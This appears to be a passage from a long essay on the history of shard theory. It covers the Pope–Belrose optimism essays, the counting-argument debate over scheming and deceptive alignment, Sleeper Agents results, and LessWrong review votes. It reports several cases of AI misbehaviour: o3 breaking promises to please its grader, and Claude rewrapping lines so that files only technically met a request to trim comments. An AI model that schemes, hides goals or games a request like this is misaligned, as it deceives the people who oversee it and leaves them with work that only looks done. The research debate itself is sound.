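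Pope explained that explosion by comparing how often brains and evolution update. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Before culture, everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture accumulated knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers don't delete billions of steps of learning after every small change to their training code, so AI can't make the same jump by starting to keep them. Pope still thought very fast progress was possible if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expected existing alignment methods mostly to keep working. His argument shares shard theory's premise that AI training resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution,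 but it doesn't rely on shards.

In September 2023, the essay won one of the $50,000 first prizes in an Open Philanthropy contest that drew 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023). The prize also attracted critics, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Pope had compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps, and argued that its accidents hold no lessons for sane carmakers. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz objected that if such a company had come to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing. Pope answered that evolution is not an organisation and does not make decisions for the reasons organisations do. A later commenter asked whether Pope had changed his mind now that developers train models to reason at length before answering. Such reasoning adds an inner process to the outer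 one, as evolution did.

By the end of 2023, Pope and a co-author, Nora Belrose, had a website called AI Optimists. Their essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Byrnes (2023) quotes much of their case in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose argue that most children turn out reasonably well even though parents can only shape them from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. Developers have more control over an AI, they say, because they can inspect and change every parameter, control everything the AI observes, and rerun an experiment as often as they like.

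Byrnes found many of these claims plausible for systems trained like current language models. He thought they would fail for an AI that keeps learning as it runs, as a brain does, because it would be slightly different after every experiment. He also credited people's decency mainly to innate drives rather than upbringing, and nobody knows how to write those drives down. Even if the technical problem had an easy solution, he expected somebody to build an AI that ruthlessly pursued some goal, whether to make money, to win a war or just to see what would happen.

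In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) said he had only skimmed the essay. He mainly objected that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding them, and that researchers were making slow progress on understanding them.

### The counting argument

On 27 February 2024, Belrose and Pope (2024) published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They attacked what they considered a central reason for expecting deceptive alignment, which they took from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. He calls a deceptively aligned system a schemer. The argument has four steps:

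1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that its reward covers.
3. So, among the models that earn high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training should therefore be expected to produce a schemer.

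The second step is that a model that wants to fill the galaxy with paper clips has the same reason to behave well in training as one that wants to fill it with poetry. Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument. He argued that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope argued that the reasoning from "there are more possible schemers" to "the model is probably a schemer" would also prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example was a network that Caballero and colleagues had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 pairs. That leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that fit all the training data. A function picked at random from these would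 get an unseen sum right about once in 19,999 tries, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen.

This is true even though bad networks exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but still ended at a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

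Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome gets equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. In *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a LessWrong user illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is:

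- 1/3, if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circle
- 1/2, if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles
- 1/4, if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle

Carlsmith replied in the comments that people can't do without some reasoning of this kind. He gave the example of Bob, who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he recently played golf in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses shouldn't change that estimate much. Carlsmith thought that, in the same way, it was reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had tested it, and that the good news about overfitting doesn't settle the question of scheming. He agreed that direct evidence about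 which networks training favours would matter far more than any count.

The addition example shows that a count alone can't make scheming probable. But Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously was perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. To support that, they needed evidence that training actively avoids schemers, which they only sketched. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. They promised a fuller treatment in a later post, but Pope's LessWrong profile lists nothing newer than this essay.

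Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, which are complete tables of inputs and outputs, when they should have counted programs. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, the program begins with any given sequence of k bits with probability 1/2^k, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. A program that memorises its training data has to be long, so counting programs correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

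A simplicity prior can still favour schemers. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the simplest aligned goal, 10 bits to specify that a model has some long-term goal, and 15 more to specify which one. Each particular long-term goal then takes 25 bits, so it is less likely than the aligned goal. But Hubinger assumed that any long-term goal would make the model deceptive, so their probabilities can be added together. The total is 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024, compared with 1/2^20, or about 1 in a million, for the aligned goal. These numbers are invented, and the result would be reversed if specifying an aligned goal took fewer bits than specifying that the model has some long-term goal.

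One of the essay's authors replied that this method favours short programs by design, so it is not neutral, and that there is no reason to expect neural networks to follow it. Hubinger considered it a reasonable first approximation. Turner wanted to know what share of a network's possible parameter settings would produce a schemer, and thought nobody could yet work that out. Hubinger agreed that researchers didn't understand those settings well enough. They agreed more than the tone of the comments suggests about how little anyone could prove by counting, and disagreed largely about how worried to be in the meantime.

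**Whether any goal will do.** Shard theory is most relevant to the second step, which is easiest to accept if a mind stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues whatever goal is stored. Belrose and Pope thought training would rarely produce such a mind. They quoted Beren Millidge, who had earlier restated shard theory in machine learning terms, on how inefficient the separation would be, since the network would have to store information useful only for goals it doesn't have. They expected an AI to learn "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics" instead, and regarded a goal as a label that people attach to the resulting behaviour. Pope had already told Filan in June 2023 that he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligent systems can have more or less any goal.

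They added that even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it dangerously. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, and a second network to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would select strange ones that the second network mistakenly scores well, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would have no particular tendency to select blackmail, because nothing in the second network's training would give blackmail an unusually good score.

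Carlsmith answered that explicit goals often explain what people do. For example, a person buys a flight to New York because they want to go there. If AIs plan like that, he argued, they have goals in a strong enough sense to scheme. But he conceded that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if "goals" were only a loose description of how models behave.

This was an opportunity for shard theory. Good evidence that capable agents keep many situational values, rather than coming to act on one lasting goal, would have weakened the case for scheming at a point where Carlsmith admitted it could be weakened. But the theory's only sustained experiment had been on a maze-solving mouse, and Belrose and Pope didn't mention it or use the word "shard". They didn't need shard theory, because if we can't learn what training produces by counting, the argument fails whatever goals turn out to be.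 Their view of goals is also closer to Pope's version of the theory, which describes behaviour, than to Turner's.

The argument for scheming assumes that a model with a secret goal would keep earning high reward, so training would not remove the goal. Belrose and Pope had denied this in "AI is easy to control". They expected gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, to dismantle the circuitry behind a secret plan and reuse it for the task. Byrnes pointed out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts. But he suspected that the brain changes desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent, so the comparison may not apply to language models.

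Hubinger cited his team's Sleeper Agents experiments, in which further training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Another commenter objected that the researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into the models, so they had shown only that it can persist, not that it arises naturally. Hubinger agreed that he had overstated the results when he said they disproved the idea that training would remove deception.

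Two later findings count against Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want. Azarbal and colleagues found that training on honest answers can make a model cheat more, and o3 was ready to break promises when it believed that its grader wanted the task finished. These findings don't confirm the counting argument, because a model that lies to please its grader may have no goal beyond the current episode, in which case it would not be a schemer in Carlsmith's terms. Even so, the behaviour was not benign, although Belrose and Pope had described the motives of non-schemers as benign by definition.

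### How Pope and Turner came to differ about the danger

On 5 March 2024, a week after the counting essay was published, Turner published a memo he had written for a retreat after seeing a draft of the essay. He argued that many well-known arguments for existential risk from AI were wrong. Besides the counting argument, he criticised Nick Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that RL typically creates systems that seek to maximise reward. Discarding such arguments had made him more optimistic.

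Turner was more careful than Pope in his conclusions. He did not claim that alignment was easy, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. He rejected the idea that larger models, with pretraining and a little RL, would become schemers without anyone training them to pursue goals. Carlsmith's estimate, however, was for goal-directed models trained on long and varied tasks, so Turner's memo did not address much of Carlsmith's concern. The later o3 results also came from a long RL run, which is closer to Carlsmith's case. Turner still worried about people giving large projects to AI agents, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power.

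Pope's estimates of the danger had been falling. He put it at about 5 per cent in March 2023, and he and Belrose put it at 1 per cent later that year. In a February 2024 profile by Oregon State University, he put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1 per cent. These figures may not all refer to the same event, but they suggest growing optimism. He was more concerned that control of AI would become too centralised, that people would use it for censorship, and that it could halt social progress by locking in present values.

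Turner's public statements became more pessimistic. At a 2025 reunion at Grinnell College, where he had been an undergraduate, he said his gut feeling was that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from artificial general intelligence. He still didn't think it was technically hard to get an AI to prioritise the goals its developers intended. He worried that companies were racing each other, that totalitarian governments would use the technology, and that nobody could test safety methods on superintelligent systems before they existed.

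By September 2026, Turner's LessWrong profile listed an op-ed called *I Worked at Google DeepMind. You Should Listen to the Warnings About AI*. He also described a smaller problem there. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to trim the comments in a large project. About halfway through, it stopped trimming and instead rewrapped more than 10,000 lines so that the remaining 148 files technically met his request.

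Turner was still calling shard theory broadly correct in October 2024, so accepting it didn't commit anyone to Pope's level of optimism. The theory is about how values form, but the risk from AI also depends on how developers train their systems, what people ask those systems to do, and whether companies and governments behave responsibly.

### Did these essays take the theory's place?

The dates fit this explanation fairly well for Pope. Between March 2023 and February 2024 he wrote four long essays against pessimism, two alone and two with Belrose. He evidently still had time to write and was willing to argue, but he had changed his subject.

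The change was gradual. In June 2023, after his first two essays of this kind, he was still explaining shard theory to Filan at length. Between the evolution essay and the counting essay, his profile also lists a report on a project by his scholars in the shard theory stream of MATS, but that project was practical work on changes in language models, and he published no new theory. His last solo post on the shard theory page came seven months before his reply to Yudkowsky, so the essays may have filled a gap that already existed. They probably explain why he didn't return to the theory better than why he stopped.

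The turn to arguments for optimism doesn't explain why Turner stopped working on theory. He had moved to experiments about fifteen months before his memo, and spent most of that time trying to get away from arguments on LessWrong. He gave Pope feedback on an addition to the reply to Yudkowsky, but published no comparable essay in 2023. Belrose had her own version of shard theory but had not written any of the original sequence. The people who had tried hardest to make the theory precise, such as Lang, Steiner and Baker, wrote none of these essays, so the turn can't explain why they stopped either.

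There is only slight evidence that readers came to see shard theory as one side in a dispute about risk. A reader of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* thanked Pope for helping someone without a machine learning background to understand "the other side of Eliezer's arguments", but was describing the essay, not the theory. Carlsmith and Hubinger answered the counting essay with arguments about probability and simplicity, and didn't focus on shard theory. If shard theory had become closely identified with the optimists, their critics would probably have attacked it more often.

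The debate has since continued largely without its founders. The LessWrong user who brought up Bertrand's paradox in 2026 linked to both the counting essay and Turner's memo, but thought that counting arguments should still carry some weight. When a commenter insisted that only a vanishing fraction of random networks would be friendly, the user replied that only a vanishing fraction of the possible DNA sequences for animals as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that produces them. New authors also argued against pessimism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they thought relied on vague theory and long parables instead of evidence.

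## How readers on the forum judged it

LessWrong's annual review is a likely place to see whether readers had grown tired of shard theory. Each December, users begin reviewing posts from the previous calendar year and vote on which have held up. The review of posts from 2022 ran from December 2023 into early 2024, when new posts about the theory had almost stopped.

### The vote

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* describes three stages. Users could first cast preliminary votes on any of the year's 5,330 posts, and 579 received them. The 363 posts with at least two votes were then open to written reviews, and the 168 that received a review went to a final vote. Each of the 333 voters had a budget of 500 points and could rate a post as good (roughly 1 point), important (4) or extremely important (9), or vote against it.

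| Post | Final place |
|---|---|
| Turner's reward essay | 5th |
| Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment | 13th |
| The founders' opening essay, on humans as evidence about alignment | 44th |
| The founders' central essay | 49th |
| Soares's critique of Turner's plan for an AI that cares about diamonds | 117th |
| Turner's essay on why the genome can't directly specify values | 146th |

Four of the founders' essays finished in the top 50, which the site displays separately as the best of the year. The reward essay had also placed fifth in the preliminary vote (RobertM, 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*). Turner's essay on inner and outer alignment finished two places above "Simulators", the founding essay of simulator theory, which people kept writing posts about for years. Readers' opinions of the main essays probably don't explain why the two programs fared differently after 2023.

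A high ranking doesn't mean that voters agreed with a post. First place went to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and third went to an essay that disputes parts of it. Finalists received about 30 votes on average, so the gap between 44th and 49th means very little.

The gap between 5th and 146th place is more informative. The genome essay has 42 karma on the Alignment Forum, the fourth-highest among the first nine posts listed under *Shard Theory*, but it finished near the bottom of the review. Voters seem to have valued the founders' writing on reward and training more than their writing on the origins of human values.

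### Had other people said it first?

*Reward is not the optimization target* received three reviews, while the average finalist received between one and two. One reviewer had already read about inner alignment in a 2019 paper that Evan Hubinger co-wrote, and in popular explanations of it. They could repeat the paper's terms but didn't understand them until they read Turner's essay some months later. They ranked the essay among the best posts of the year, though they agreed with critics that it went a bit too far. They also found it meandering but admitted they couldn't put the point any better. They called its title a "sazen", forum slang for a phrase that sums up an idea for people who already understand it but doesn't convey it to anyone else.

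Some of the researchers who wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) thought it had already made Turner's point. One argued that the paper's account of deceptive alignment depends on that point, because a model can deceive the training process only if training strengthens whatever computations the model already has. Turner objected that the paper still called the reward function an "objective", which he compared to calling a blue cake red.

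The co-author thought explanations often failed in the same way. Person A explains an idea, but person B doesn't get it from the explanation. B works it out alone and writes a new explanation, believing it is the first to contain the idea. Person C then fails to get it from B. The co-author thought Turner was probably B. Turner said he would change his mind if somebody found several earlier comments that made the point. He could recall only one, by Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum. Turner later reread an older essay on the difference between utility and reward, and conceded that at least some people had understood the point.

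Hubinger liked Turner's essay and mainly disputed the claim that most alignment researchers still made the mistake. Richard Ngo thought Turner had overcorrected. He argued that even if a reward function only shapes an agent's motivations, improving it is one of the few good tools developers have. Turner answered that he had little idea which changes would produce better motivations.

Turner kept finding examples of the mistake, including a slide from a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. One commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward, but Turner was fairly sure Bengio meant the trained policies themselves.

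The idea seems to have circulated before 2022, but the reviewer's experience suggests that Turner taught it to people who had missed it. That is enough to explain why the essay placed high, but it would not give researchers who already knew the idea a reason to join a new program.

A review of the central essay broadened the complaint about originality. The reviewer thought most of the theory's claims were at least approximately true, but almost none of the true ones were new. Most had already appeared in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a machine for predicting its own input, or in models of the mind as a group of agents. The new claims, such as the one about the genome, seemed somewhat confused to the reviewer. The reviewer credited the theory with making these ideas visible to alignment researchers, and with leading some people at AI companies to think about the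 mathematical structure of human values.

Friendlier readers had noticed similar overlaps in 2022 and treated them as good news. One quoted an account of how the lamprey, a parasitic fish, decides what to do. Regions of its brain each "bid" for one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, and another structure lets the strongest bid through. The reader thought shard theory was more likely to be right if its founders had rediscovered something neuroscientists already knew. Others mentioned research on RL agents that switch between learned sub-policies, a theory of consciousness in which many processes compete for attention, and work in economics on people who construct their preferences only when they have to choose.

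These parallels are some evidence that brains settle conflicts by something like bidding. They are much weaker evidence about whether a network trained by RL does the same, which matters more for alignment.

### The vocabulary

The critical reviewer also thought the theory's new terms cut it off from existing research. Alignment researchers who learned the word "shard" would not know where to look for earlier work, and specialists from other fields would struggle to contribute. The reviewer suspected that the forum encouraged new terms by giving people more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to the old one.

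One reader of the central essay questioned even the familiar word "values", pointing out that philosophers would call most of the founders' "values" desires, since a person can believe that something is good without being moved to pursue it. Turner replied that only values that motivate action matter for alignment, because an AI that believed human flourishing was good but did nothing about it would be a failure. The reader accepted this but still thought the word was often ambiguous.

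The name probably helped the theory spread. In their notice featuring the central essay, LessWrong's curators called it "Big if true" but feared that the theory was getting a bit too popular because its name was cool. Turner denied picking the name for its sound. He said he had wanted to suggest crystals, which start as fragments, grow and are fairly rigid.

The reviewer's complaint could plausibly explain why so few outsiders took up the theory, but little direct evidence supports this. Several commenters translated the theory's terms into those of their own fields without much difficulty.

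### Was it right about people?

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote the most detailed criticism of the theory's psychology. He objected to the founders' assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out locally random and that genes supply little more than some crude reward circuits. He called this a "relatively Blank Slate" view and argued that heritability research contradicts it.

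Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that goes with genetic differences. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, which found an average heritability of 49 per cent. For political values the figure is about 40 per cent. He also argued that if genes only set up the reward circuits and experience shapes the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

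Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without being hardcoded. Mathematical ability is probably heritable, but he doubted that evolution had hardcoded mathematics into the brain. Genes might instead affect how well certain regions learn.

A simple model shows that this reply works. Suppose the strength of a value is:

strength = sensitivity of the reward circuit × number of rewarded experiences

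Three people with inherited sensitivities of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 each have 100 rewarded experiences and develop the same value, at strengths of 80, 100 and 120. All three learned the value through reward, but its heritability is 100 per cent because only their genes differ.

Miller's argument about age is also weaker than it looks. Intelligence is not a value, and a reader of the central essay quoted a twin study in which the heritability of most personality traits fell as people aged. Another commenter pointed out that inborn rewards can change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty, so a value can emerge late and still depend on genes.

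Miller also argued that the genome doesn't need to "scan" a finished spine to build one, so it shouldn't need to scan the brain to build a fear of death. But a spine is always in the same place, while the founders argued that each brain forms its concept of death in a place that can't be predicted from the genome.

Miller's evidence makes shard theory less simple without refuting it. If so many values are heritable, inborn differences between people must matter a great deal, and a theory that focuses on their reward history leaves out much of the explanation. Miller thought the problem might not be fatal and imagined a "Shard Theory 2.0" with a better account of genetics.

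*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (June 2024) compares shard theory with research on learning and raises a second psychological objection, that the theory neglects top-down influences, meaning the effects of a person's existing beliefs and expectations on what they learn. For example, a child who believes that a teacher praises everybody may learn little from the teacher's praise. Such influences would make the learning of values less local than shard theory suggests. The paper also finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate one event with another.

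Readers had raised versions of this objection in 2022. The founders had suggested that people come to care about children partly because an inborn circuit rewards them for seeing smiles. One reader asked whether an adult without that circuit would fail to care about a drowning child, since adults can also understand what is happening. Another argued that people learn most of their values through language, which passes on what societies have worked out over a long time.

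This objection persisted partly because the theory was unfinished. The founders had said they would cover moral reflection, imitation and culture in later essays, but they stopped before giving a full account of them.

### Wei Dai's unanswered questions

Wei Dai asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually maximise a single utility function. He had asked the theory's proponents this before, and none of them had engaged with the question. Turner then answered by sketching an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds.

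In a follow-up question, Wei Dai asked whether competition might force AIs to become single-minded optimisers before they were ready, or to build more competitive and more dangerous AIs, even if shards could in principle work out a good agreement. He compared this to people's difficulty in stopping their own AI race. The question matters because the founders' case for safety depends on an AI keeping many values, and a theory about how training forms those values can't show that they would survive such pressure.

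He was also the participant who complained of unanswered objections in the December 2023 thread about LessWrong, where he warned Turner that experiments can become obsolete. Image generators had recently switched to a different type of network, which probably wasted much of researchers' work on controlling the old type.

Turner explained that he had focused on MIRI instead because its ideas were influential, he had friends there, and it bothered him that the institute still got so much funding and attention. Another commenter thought MIRI's influence was reason enough to focus on it, and was confused that Wei Dai's comment had received so many upvotes. The votes suggest that other readers also wanted the theory's proponents to answer its critics, so those readers had probably not lost interest in the subject.

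### Did anyone call it unfalsifiable?

No one calls shard theory unfalsifiable in the two reviews described above, the comments on the central essay, or a later thread that reassessed the theory. Miller described it as a falsifiable theory in a heading of his critique. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* had likewise said that the theory made several predictions about both people and AI systems.

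Three commenters on the central essay came close to making the charge. The first, who was new to the forum, asked for falsifiable predictions. Turner answered that the best way to refute the theory was to attack its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't do RL. He admitted that the theory as a whole was hard to test by experiment, because a person's shards depend so much on their particular history. The theory did not rule out "wide swaths of values or actions".

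The second commenter compared the theory to AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. One of its networks estimates how good a position is and presumably reacts differently in different contexts. The commenter asked whether "shards" predicted anything that "a neural network learns this" did not.

The third disputed the founders' hypothetical example of something the theory rules out, that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. The founders had argued that no past reward would have produced such a shard. The commenter replied that sunflowers resemble other things with a history of reward, such as calm places that aren't school or work, and that this history could produce a shard linking nature with timidity. Turner asked how such rewards would create timidity in particular, and the commenter had no detailed answer. But the exchange shows how hard it is to rule out a shard without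 knowing everything that has ever rewarded a person.

The central essay contains a better example of the problem. The founders used shards to explain the sunk-cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon something one has already invested in, and then mentioned a pigeon experiment that seemed to contradict their explanation. They responded that probably no theory could explain every result on cognitive biases, and that they might have applied shard theory wrongly. Both may be true, but if a theory's defenders can always respond this way, experiments can do little to refute it.

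Readers did sometimes judge the theory on evidence. One asked about mothers who look after their first baby immediately, without ever having been rewarded for it, and about the salt-deprived rats that Pope later discussed on AXRP. Someone replied that a version of the theory based only on reward and prediction "loses points" on both. Turner began his answer with "I don't know" when another reader asked how reward circuits could produce romantic jealousy.

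Readers worried about testability almost from the start, but they mostly expressed this by asking questions. They asked them in 2022, when posts on the theory were earning high karma, and the experimental posts of 2023 scored even higher. There is no sign that a growing number of readers gave up on the theory because nobody could test it.

### The question reopened

In March 2026, a LessWrong user proposed re-evaluating shard theory. The commenter who answered in most detail called the theory a fairly good account of how people usually behave and how current language models make decisions, but "dangerously incomplete" for predicting more capable systems. The commenter also thought the theory suited animals better than adult humans, who can reflect on what they want.

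The commenter still credited the theory with two important conclusions, that language models are not maximisers and that they do not treat reward as their target. But smarter models could differ in both respects, and the commenter expected them to. A more capable system might form an accurate concept of reward and pursue it, or its competing values might give way to one goal or a stable set of goals. The commenter thought the theory ought to be useful but had probably caused more mistakes than progress so far.

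This resembles the worry Wei Dai raised years earlier. Four months after the thread, the o3 study weakened the second conclusion even for existing models.

### Tired readers or tired writers?

The evidence that writers grew tired is much stronger than the evidence that readers did. Eight months before the review began, Turner was already joking in *Definitive confirmation of shard theory* about the dozens of hours he had spent on theory, explanations and comment threads. Readers ranked his reward essay fifth out of thousands of posts when hardly anyone was still writing about the theory, and they kept asking for answers that its proponents no longer wanted to give.

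Votes for old essays don't show that readers wanted more of them, since people can value an idea as background knowledge without expecting anything new from it. The critical reviewer, for example, thought that people should read at least the basics of shard theory to understand what others were talking about. The people who wrote commentaries in January 2023 and then stopped may also have valued it this way, though none of them is known to have explained why they moved on.
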